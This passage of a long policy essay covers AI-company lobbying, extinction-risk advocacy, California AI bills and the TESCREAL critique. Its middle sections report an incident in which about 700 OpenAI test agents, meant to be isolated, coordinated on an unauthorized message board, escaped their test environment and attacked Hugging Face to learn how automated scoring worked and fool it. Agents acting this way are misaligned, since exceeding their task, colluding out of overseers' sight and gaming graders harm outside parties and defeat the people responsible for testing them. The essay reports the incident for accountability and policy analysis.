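OpenAI's record in Europe fits the charge best. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that AI could do great harm and proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. OpenAI had already lobbied in Brussels against treating general-purpose systems as "high-risk" in the EU's AI Act, a label that carries requirements for transparency and human oversight. In September 2022 the company sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. Time magazine published the paper the following June. A week after the Senate hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

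Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said in remarks the institute reproduces that "there's always a qualifier" when OpenAI asks for regulation. The company wanted rules for artificial general intelligence, or for models above some threshold, but not for anything it was already selling. West thought companies knew that some regulation was coming and supported mild measures to head off bolder ones.

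An executive who believes that only future models are dangerous could honestly ask for licensing of those models and light regulation of today's. Altman's later testimony makes this reading harder to accept. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead in the technology. Models had become much more capable over the previous two years, so by his earlier reasoning the case for licensing had grown stronger. He may have changed his mind, or he may have found licensing easier to support when a new agency seemed far off.

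In Europe, campaigners who warned of extinction disagreed with OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute, like Gebru and AI Now, wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose systems. Campaigners and most companies were similarly divided over American legislation.

| Proposal | Extinction-risk advocates | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's coverage of general-purpose systems (2022–23) | Future of Life Institute wanted it | OpenAI sought lighter treatment |
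| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave qualified support after amendments; Musk supported it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Supported it | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed it | OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws; Amodei opposed the ban |

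SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill that Newsom vetoed, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. Anthropic at first objected to also letting the state act before any harm had occurred. After legislators weakened that part, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

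Most large companies fought SB 1047, a bill that would have turned fear of extinction into law. If they had been spreading that fear to get regulation, they should have welcomed the bill. Yandle's comparison requires that extinction-risk advocates and the companies want the same rules, and the companies' opposition is strong evidence that they don't. It is weaker evidence about what the companies would like for themselves, because SB 1047 exempted small developers and so offered large ones no protection from new rivals. OpenAI might have supported a bill that burdened its competitors more.

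The arguments in that fight also counted against the charge. Several prominent opponents called the dangers the bill addressed speculative. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest models without considering whether anyone was using them in risky settings or for critical decisions. West had made a similar complaint about thresholds. A demand to focus on actual uses gave Newsom a public reason to spare the largest companies a binding rule.

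Companies have mostly asked for deregulation on grounds other than extinction. When OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws in March 2025, it stressed competition with China. The House then passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Gebru told The Paper that the China argument and the extinction narrative support each other, because both involve the claim that the right people must get the technology before the wrong ones do. But the China argument works without mentioning extinction, and companies that scoff at extinction warnings use it too.

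Some in the industry have spent money to oppose laws that extinction-risk advocates want. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, a state law on catastrophic risks from the largest models. OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including the Future of Life Institute, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. It would have had little reason to subpoena these groups if it thought they were unwittingly serving its interests.

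Anthropic is harder to classify, because it warns more loudly than its rivals and has also supported some regulation. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Its endorsement of SB 53 is consistent with honest concern. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but it lacks SB 1047's audits and liability for catastrophes. However, Anthropic said it already followed many of the required practices, so the law demanded little change from it and might demand more from less careful competitors. This is probably the strongest evidence of Stigler's kind of capture in AI, though a company that behaves well and wants others to do the same would also endorse such a law.

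The laws that did pass left a large gap. According to Toner, existing policies on advanced models mostly neglect how companies use unreleased models internally, so none would have required OpenAI to tell even a government agency about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. She wrote that the public knew about the attack only because both companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI had its own rules for dangerous capabilities, which Platformer describes as an effort at self-regulation. AI companies had therefore largely succeeded in resisting binding rules, whether or not talk of extinction helped.

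### When the machine gets the blame

Reports of the attack on Hugging Face also set off an argument about wording. The Verge's *The rise of AI 'civilizations' and the fall of corporate responsibility* says that either OpenAI attacked Hugging Face after losing control of its own tools, or a succession of AI "civilizations" did. Freire and colleagues suggest that grammar encourages the second wording. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France," the verb gives ChatGPT the role of a speaker, and readers may then assume that it means what it says. The verb "attacked" can likewise lead readers to assume intent when its subject is an AI.

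Ringer argues that companies "launder responsibility" through their tools, and gives an example from mathematics. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in the subject, had signed a declaration against the way AI companies use famous open problems to show off their models. Ringer thinks the companies are rushing out results in a way that disempowers mathematicians, and writes that "the disempowerment is coming from inside the house." Managers decided to do this, but people may accept it as the inevitable effect of powerful tools.

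Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, makes a similar complaint about executives. He thinks Altman and Amodei talk as if they were "passive witnesses" to an inevitable danger that someone else should prevent. Gebru worries about companies avoiding blame in more ordinary cases. In her interview with The Paper, she asked whether a company whose chatbot tells a child something dangerous will answer that the chatbot said it.

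In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Minjoo Joo (2024) tested whether people reason this way. In three studies, participants who attributed a more human-like mind to an AI system were more willing to blame it for a wrong. In some cases, but not all, they also blamed the people involved less. So talk of machines with minds seems to give people something else to blame, but it doesn't reliably reduce the blame they place on the humans involved.

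### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed independent account of OpenAI's hacking test is METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

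They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and looked for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a short summary under the same title, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

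California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gave a different account when he sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes his office as saying that the company tested models it "knew to be dangerous" without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that OpenAI left out protections it builds into its public models and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he considers the attack "entirely foreseeable." No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

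Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he claims the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 publicly. He wants court orders to end the practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant per violation. Before California sued, a coalition of state attorneys general had reached similar conclusions, accusing the company of running an experimental model without adequate safeguards, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from Sunday's office.

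The two accounts agree about the event, including the number of agents, 700. They differ mainly because they address different questions, and OpenAI helped choose METR's. Under the terms they agreed with OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' behavior but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or the planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information, though Wijk and colleagues say they flagged anything important that it removed. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

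This is better evidence for the critics than any choice of verb. In August, the public got a long outside study of what the agents had done, but the main account of OpenAI's wrongdoing came from OpenAI itself. A reader could easily learn the agents' motives in detail and little about the managers'. In its reply to the lawsuit, OpenAI then cited its decision to commission an independent report as a sign of its openness.

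Gebru goes further and denies that METR's work amounts to an audit. She told The Paper that METR takes money from effective altruists, including the early Anthropic investor Tallinn, and belongs to the same social circle as the people it evaluates. She wants experienced cybersecurity experts to do the auditing. Her doubts about METR's independence are reasonable, though Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation except free access to its models, worth about $400,000. METR also agrees with much of what she wants. The Decoder reports that after the incident, METR called for independent investigations into whether a developer's training caused such behavior and whether the planned countermeasures would work.

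### Whether describing the machine excuses the maker

Gebru's description of the attack is simpler than METR's. She said OpenAI trained models to exploit weaknesses and then tested them, and they did what they had learned to do in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. She finds the idea of a superpowerful AI out of control absurd. Her conclusion about OpenAI's security is plausible, and the company has since promised stricter isolation and more monitoring. But her description leaves out that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and that they recognized the attack was not part of their task.

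One can accept that and still hold OpenAI responsible. The law has long held owners liable for some harms caused by things that act in ways the owners did not choose. Under the traditional English and American rule, an owner who knew his dog was dangerous is liable if it bites someone, without further proof of carelessness. An owner who had spent years telling the neighbors his dog might kill someone would therefore be worse off in court than one who could show that his dog had always been placid.

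Bonta's complaint uses similar reasoning. In a passage Smalley quotes, his lawyers write that OpenAI's models "can often take destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to complete their tasks. They use this to show that the company should have expected trouble, and they point out that OpenAI had warned of AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years. Companies that predict disaster therefore supply evidence for people who later sue them, so such predictions are a poor way to escape blame.

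Describing how the machine behaved can also show how much care its maker should have taken. A modest barrier is enough during a test if models only ever do what people ask, but not if hundreds of them may cooperate for days on something nobody asked for. Denying that models can act this way makes it easier for a company to say it could not have known.

The conflict arises when people go from saying that the model did something nobody ordered to saying that nobody could have prevented it. In negligence cases, a defendant can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an independent and unforeseeable act came between the defendant's mistake and the harm. OpenAI's public reply to the lawsuit slightly resembles this argument. Its spokesperson said that Bonta had singled the company out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab," which presents the attack as an unsolved scientific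 problem. Training models that never misbehave may well be such a problem, but keeping a test off the open internet is a matter of engineering and money.

California already bars the crudest version of this defense. Under AB 316, which Newsom signed in 2025, a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. Duball reports that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a law firm have brought a class action over the Hugging Face attack, arguing that the agents' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. The law is less settled elsewhere. Anthropic told prospective investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it was unclear which laws applied to harm from chatbots.

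Freire and colleagues offer a term that covers both facts, "agentic tool." Such a tool can pursue goals with some autonomy, but people set its goals and limits and decide where to use it. The term doesn't imply that the tool has human-like motives or moral responsibility. Wijk and colleagues could use it to describe what the agents did while leaving accountability with the builders, where the Stochastic Parrots authors said in 2023 that it belongs.

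An interviewer for The Paper asked Gebru about American press reports that a military AI system had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, and that officers had prepared to board it before one of them found the mistake. She blamed both the companies that market unreliable systems for such work and the users who act on unchecked output. Although the system hadn't escaped human control, Gebru thinks extinction warnings contribute to such mistakes, because people who believe in an almost divine machine will trust it with decisions it can't handle.

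Lawsuits also come after the damage. Amba Kak, AI Now's co-executive director, made this point in August about a settlement over social media's harm to children, saying that society can't rely on fines and litigation and needs "rules of the road" (Democracy Now!, *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate*, 2026). Many extinction-risk advocates would agree, since nobody could sue after an extinction.

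### Campaigns against the companies

The best answer to the charge of serving the companies is that many extinction-risk advocates attack them. Connor Leahy, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Democracy Now! that governments should "criminalize the creation of superintelligence" just as they outlaw private nuclear bombs. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly want such a ban. Many researchers outside the companies share his fear. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or higher.

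On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision that February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. Tegmark signed, along with the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

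Anthropic was the natural target for anyone who wanted to prove that safety campaigners are not its agents. It employs many people from their circles, shares some of their donors and uses their language more than its rivals do. The statement also came just before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, when bad publicity could hurt it most. A skeptic could answer that Hendrycks, the center's director, has advised Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, though only for a token salary. Some signatories want AI to advance faster, so not all of them signed out of fear of extinction.

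Other advocates are less critical of the executives. When Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for international standards in September, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations concerned with extinction from AI, vouched for their sincerity, though he granted in Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) that there were reasons to be cynical about them. Six days after that appeal, Amodei signed the voluntary standards in Washington. An endorsement from a committed opponent of their work is valuable to executives in this position, and Yandle's Baptists gave the same kind of help without being asked.

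The campaigners' complaint against Anthropic resembles what ethics scholars say happened to them at Google. Anthropic hired people from the movement and adopted its warnings, then dropped the promise to pause that the movement cared about most. By Gamson's standard, Anthropic appears to have co-opted the extinction-risk advocates.

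## The TESCREAL argument about the origins of extinction warnings

Gebru and Torres argue that most of the campaigners who call Anthropic unsafe and the executives who run it belong to a single tradition, even though the two groups look like opponents. They call this tradition TESCREAL, an acronym for the seven ideologies that make it up, and trace it to eugenics. Its followers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do nearly anything a person can, to bring paradise if all goes well and extinction if it doesn't.

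They coined the acronym while Torres was curating a series on present-day eugenics for an online magazine, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Their paper appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the scholarly journal First Monday. In Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, one of the people behind the issue recalls gathering papers about power in AI that other venues had not taken, and says the contributors reviewed one another's work. Because the reviewers shared a theme, they may have been slow to ask whether the acronym's seven parts belong together, which critics have asked ever since.

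### The seven ideologies

The letters roughly follow the order in which the movements arose.

| Ideology | Central idea | A leading figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds | Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Reason and technology can push back decay and death without limit | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Machines will soon surpass human intelligence and transform everything | Ray Kurzweil |
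| Cosmism, in its modern form | Humans should merge with machines and spread through the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as they can | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Toby Ord |

Rationalism here means an internet community, not the philosophy of Descartes. Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in a magazine close to effective altruism, treats cosmism as nearly a synonym for extropianism and notes that without it the letters can be rearranged to spell REALEST.

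The seven terms in the TESCREAL acronym name different kinds of thing. Singularitarianism is largely a prediction, and a person could believe it and still dread the outcome. Longtermism is an ethical view, while effective altruism and rationalism are communities whose members disagree about a great deal. Gebru and Torres need more evidence than a list of definitions to treat the seven as one bundle.

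### The grounds for one bundle

Gebru and Torres first trace the ancestry of the TESCREAL ideologies to eugenics. They divide modern eugenics into two waves, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The first wave began with Francis Galton, who worked in the wake of Darwin, and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters wanted to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer a way to alter people within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the other six ideologies grew out of transhumanism or stayed close to it.

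Gebru and Torres also point to the movements' overlapping membership. Bostrom, for example, posted on the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, helped develop longtermism at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence*. They place Musk and Altman in several of the movements too.

The members have friends in common and similar hopes for the future. Many look forward to a transformed humanity that lives among the stars, exists as software or no longer ages. Gebru and Torres compare this outlook to eschatology, the part of theology that deals with the ultimate fate of humanity, because it includes both a paradise and an apocalypse. Finally, they find the old eugenicists' attitudes in the new movements, above all a preoccupation with IQ.

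*TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, dates the movement to the early 1990s but also gives it a second root in the Russian Cosmists of the nineteenth century. Their founder, Nikolai Fedorov, hoped that science would raise the dead, which is hardly a eugenic aim. So even in Torres's account, Anglo-American eugenics is only part of the movement's ancestry.

### Utopia and doom as one project

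People who follow AI often divide its enthusiasts into accelerationists, who want it built as fast as possible, and "doomers," who expect it to kill everyone. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco, which raised tension between the two groups. RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that Torres still considers their dispute a family quarrel. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes an earlier comparison by Torres, who found the effective accelerationism and effective altruism movements' visions of the future "more or less identical."

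Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers the extinction of intelligent life from Earth, but also the permanent loss of that life's potential for a desirable future. If people lived contentedly for a million years but never developed the technology to become much more than they are, Bostrom would count that as an existential catastrophe too. A person who accepts this definition has reason both to fear AGI and to want somebody to build it eventually. Gebru and Torres observe that prominent people who warn of the danger also say the potential benefits are worth the risk.

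The advertising and capture charges are hard to reconcile with evidence that some executives are sincere, such as Musk's remarks in 2015 and Amodei's worry about a race in 2017. Gebru and Torres can accept that evidence because, in their account, an executive who sincerely expects either paradise or ruin will regard discrimination or pollution along the way as minor by comparison.

DAIR accuses the TESCREAL movement of using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability, which Gebru and Torres call "co-opting safety." A company that frames AGI as a safety problem can present itself as humanity's protector while it sells products that harm people now. Engineers have long used the word "safety" for things like seat belts and circuit breakers. If a company applies it to a future superintelligence, people may forget to ask whether the current chatbot is safe in the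 older sense.

Brennan concedes that the acronym can help outsiders see what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Yet both believe that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that intelligent descendants of humanity should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

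The comparison also shows why it is a mistake to speak of one project. Republicans and Democrats both support liberal democracy, but it still matters a great deal which party wins. If Yudkowsky got his way, the AGI race would stop. Brennan notes that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so on the most urgent policy question, Yudkowsky is closer to Torres than to Andreessen.

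*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, argues, much as Seymour does, that the threat of apocalypse has spurred believers to develop AGI first. That describes the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic well, but not groups such as ControlAI that campaign for a ban.

### Systems with a defined task

Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead of AGI. Their argument starts from ordinary engineering. Suppose a hospital wants software to translate its forms into Dhivehi. A tester can collect the forms, ask fluent speakers to check the translations, count the mistakes that would change a patient's dose, and set a limit on them. Each step depends on knowing what the software is for.

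AGI is meant to do everything, and no one can give it a more specific purpose. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which popularizes the TESCREAL paper, begins by noting that AGI's builders don't agree on a definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Testers can't list the situations such a system will meet, so they can't choose tests that cover them. The paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, concludes that undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety."

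Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study shows that programs with a defined task are easier to audit. The programs it tested only guessed gender, so two researchers could pick suitable photographs and count the errors for each group. An auditor of a chatbot that writes code, gives legal advice and consoles teenagers would struggle to decide when to stop testing. Undocumented training data makes such an audit even harder.

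This is a strong argument against claims that a general system is safe, but it doesn't show that every such system is dangerous. People rely on computers and newly qualified doctors, though nobody has tested them on every task they might perform. Testers can also look for particular hazards without listing all of a system's uses. For example, the AI Security Institute could find out whether Claude Mythos Preview can break into a network, even if the institute didn't know what else customers would do with the model.

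However, testing can reveal a danger more easily than it can rule one out, because the next danger may be one that nobody thought of. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of the ability used in the attack, and it is roughly the kind of failure one would expect from Gebru and Torres's argument.

Gebru and Torres understate a drawback of their alternative. General models are useful partly because nobody has to specify the task beforehand, and they have become much more capable since the paper appeared. A company could compromise by limiting a general model to a single job, such as translating those hospital forms, and testing it for that job. The test would catch many of the mistakes that matter to patients, though Gebru and Torres might object that the training data would remain undocumented.

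Mitchell, Dori-Hacohen and their coauthors cite Gebru and Torres in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), and they also want researchers to choose more specific goals. Some people who warn of extinction favor a similar policy. They want to prevent the development of autonomous, general-purpose systems that are smarter than people, and to develop trustworthy AI tools instead. They fear losing control, while Gebru and Torres object to selling a product that nobody can test. A law against such systems could satisfy both groups.

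This reasoning doesn't depend on the paper's claims about eugenics. A reader could reject the paper's whole history and still think that developers should say what a system is for before they release it. Brennan deals mostly with Torres's popular essays and doesn't address this part of the argument.

### The historical claim

The link between eugenics and transhumanism is well documented, and Huxley is one example among others. Transhumanism's links to the other movements vary in strength. The link to extropianism is clear, because extropians called themselves transhumanists. Effective altruism owes at least as much to the philosopher Peter Singer as to transhumanism. Singer argued in 1972 that people in rich countries should give far more to prevent famine. Many effective altruists joined the movement to buy malaria nets and do not want to upload their minds to computers.

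The fear of uncontrollable machines also has sources outside the TESCREAL bundle. Wiener came to it through control theory, decades before anyone identified as a singularitarian. Hinton and Bengio spent their careers on neural networks and began to warn of extinction late in life, after the systems they had helped invent improved faster than they expected. A history that traced extinction warnings only to transhumanism would leave out some of the people whose warnings have been most influential.

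Even if the warnings could be traced directly to eugenics, that would reveal little about whether they are correct. Huxley was also the first head of UNESCO and helped found the World Wildlife Fund, but that does not make wildlife conservation a form of eugenics. Ronald Fisher, a committed eugenicist, did much to establish 0.05 as the conventional threshold for a significant p-value, and researchers who study discrimination routinely use his methods.

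*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics. It traces their complaints about a promised paradise on earth to theological arguments from the early and middle twentieth century, which it claims have influenced much of the left unnoticed. Even if that is true, Gebru and Torres could still be right about AGI, just as the people they criticize could be right whatever the origins of their ideas.

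They answer that they do not infer error from ancestry alone. They think, in the abstract's words, that "many of the very same discriminatory attitudes" survive in the movement to build AGI and affect what it builds. This is a legitimate use of history, because a movement's origins can be a reason to look for such attitudes in it now. But origins don't show that the attitudes are still there, so the case depends on what people in these movements believe and do today.

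### The claim about people and money

Gebru and Torres have stronger evidence for their account of who funds and staffs AI work, though one could dispute what these connections mean. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference on the singularity that Yudkowsky's institute organized. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, which effective altruists ran, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tallinn invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

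James Hughes and Eli Sennesh made the charge of guilt by association early, in a June 2023 essay that called the attack on TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. Hughes, a sociologist who heads the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, fits the acronym awkwardly because he is a transhumanist who has argued for decades that governments should make enhancement available to everyone. He and Sennesh were still objecting in November 2025, when they discussed an "alternative futurism" on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

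Calling the paper a conspiracy theory is unfair, because Gebru and Torres work largely from published writings and reporting on financial ties, and their explanation doesn't require anyone to coordinate in secret. A better objection is that the acronym groups together movements with incompatible principles. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, has complained that the acronym implies he is a great friend of cosmists, though he has never met one.

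In reply, Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views or even know how close they are to people who do. Globaia repeats the caveat and adds that the claim concerns the ideologies driving the race. An organization can have a purpose that most of its employees ignore.

The reply avoids accusing individuals of holding the ideology, but it makes the larger claim harder to test. If most of the staff don't have to believe in a transhumanist future, then salary, curiosity and profit must explain much of what they do, and perhaps those motives would be enough without the ideology. Meta is pursuing superintelligence with few ties to effective altruism, and so are Chinese companies whose founders were never part of the Californian scene. Ideology probably explains why a few people began trying to build AGI when most of their colleagues thought it foolish, but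 it explains much less about why so many companies are trying now that investors will fund it.

The list of rich supporters has a similar weakness. Jaiswal reports that it includes Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Moskovitz, Buterin, Andreessen and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who went to prison for fraud. Gebru and Torres estimate that together they have given tens of billions of dollars to the bundle. But adding the sums together hides that Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute and the political fund that Andreessen's firm backs pay for opposite sides of the same fights.

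Hardly anyone accepts the label. Andreessen is a partial exception. Torres (2023) noted in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that his Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while. Andreessen may have been joking. The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the concept "highly polemical" and complained that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder."

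### The moral claim

Gebru and Torres call discriminatory attitudes "pervasive" in the TESCREAL community. They quote offensive statements by leading figures and note that some have supported Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and IQ. The best-known statement is a 1996 email to the extropians' list in which Bostrom used a racial slur and wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologized for it in 2023.

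This evidence establishes that some influential people have said such things and that their communities often tolerated it. Quotations can't establish that the attitudes are "pervasive", because an author naturally picks the worst ones. A survey of AGI researchers and longtermists, with a comparison group from elsewhere in the technology industry, could show how common the attitudes are. *Whose Safety?* takes the moral claim further, drawing on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the Western idea of "Man" presents one kind of person as the whole of humanity. It concludes that the humanity AI safety promises to save does not really include Black and marginalized people. Extinction would kill them too, so the argument works better against visions of a transformed humanity than against the simple wish to prevent everyone's death.

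Torres separately objects to longtermism on moral grounds, arguing that if the greatest tragedy of extinction is that trillions of future people would never be born, then it seems permissible to neglect or even harm people alive today for the sake of that future. According to an interview in Mindplex, Torres encountered transhumanism in the mid-2000s, published a criticism of it and then became "a sort of transhumanist." Torres also worked as a longtermist philosopher before turning against longtermism.

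Brennan answers that philosophers discuss repugnant thought experiments all the time and rarely act on them. The large funders in effective altruism support both present and future people, and Brennan finds little evidence of anyone harming living people to benefit future ones. In Brennan's view, the dispute is about facts, because whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI may kill everyone within thirty years, whatever they think of future generations.

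Most of the extinction warnings do not depend on longtermism, but Brennan goes too far in writing that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." Because of longtermism, donors spent heavily on dangers that most experts then thought remote. Brennan admits that longtermism may change priorities, which a moral view can do without leading anyone to commit atrocities.

Brennan also attacks Torres's own call for people to slow or completely halt technological innovation and give up trying to control nature. Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies, who depend on machines to breathe. This is a good question for Torres, but a weak objection to the 2024 paper, which argues for a different kind of technology.

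### The acronym in 2025 and 2026

The term "TESCREAL" has spread well beyond AI ethics. In July 2025, the British socialist magazine Tribune relied on Torres's account of the subject in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025). Fifteen months later, Sammons (2026) introduced TESCREAL to conservative Catholics as "an ape of Catholicism" in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*. He acknowledges that most people given the label consider it polemical, but thinks it fits them.

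Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, wants people who work on technology policy to take these beliefs seriously. Until 2025 she had dismissed them because she thought they were too outlandish to be worth her time. She now describes an "AI cult" as one half of what she calls technofascism. The other half is the Dark Enlightenment, an antidemocratic movement. Some of her peers told her that the acronym TESCREAL put them off, and she is happy to use other terms, citing a newsletter in which Torres lists some. The science writer Adam Becker speaks of "the ideology of technological salvation," and Douglas Rushkoff, who writes about digital culture, calls it "The Mindset."

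If several writers noticed the same cluster of beliefs and named it differently, the cluster is probably real, at least among the famous billionaires they all write about. But writers who have adopted the term more recently tend to omit the paper's caveats. Sammons writes that for TESCREAL believers "the great enemy is entropy." This was an extropian theme, and few effective altruists are thinking of it when they donate to a vaccine program. Maréchal describes AGI as a class of sentient, all-knowing and all-powerful beings, whereas OpenAI's charter mentions only economically valuable work. Brennan complained in 2024 that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held the rest, and this habit has become more common as the term has spread.

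### Why the argument breeds distrust of gestures

Someone who accepts the whole argument has a reason to distrust extinction-risk advocates' overtures to AI ethics scholars even before reading them. Suppose an advocate writes that biased hiring software is a serious wrong. If talk of safety already makes the AGI project look benevolent, talk of bias can do the same. A sincere advocate and a cynical one could write the same sentence, so it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. An older DAIR page quotes Torres's advice to "look under the hood" when someone brings up the existential risk of AGI.

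Proof of sincerity would do little to answer Gebru and Torres, because they object to the project of building AGI. A person can care about data workers in Nairobi while building or financing a system that depends on underpaying them. By this reasoning, an acceptable gesture would require giving something up. A laboratory could stop trying to build general systems, or a donor could move money from AGI companies to research on systems with defined tasks.

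This is a sensible way to judge companies, which can easily offer kind words. It is harder to justify for campaigners who already want to outlaw AGI, since they have given up the goal that Gebru and Torres object to. A critic who still distrusts them has to rely on the origins of their ideas or on who their friends and donors are. Those facts may justify some caution about the campaigners' motives, but they are no reason to refuse the campaigners' help with a law on exploitative data work.

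## How gestures toward bias and labor harms were received

Since 2023, extinction-risk advocates and governments that took up their concerns have acknowledged present harms many times. Prominent ethics scholars attacked most of the acknowledgments they answered. They seem not to have replied publicly to several others, which could reflect distrust or mean only that no reporter asked them.

### The extinction statement and what followed

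The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on May 30, 2023. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and many other academics. Its 22 words mention pandemics and nuclear war but no present harm from AI. But the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls it "crucial" to address the harm that people around the world already feel. Hendrycks gave malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as examples of immediate risks. He left out bias, pollution and the treatment of data workers, which Bender, Gebru, their *Stochastic Parrots* coauthors and their allies had raised against the pause letter two months earlier.

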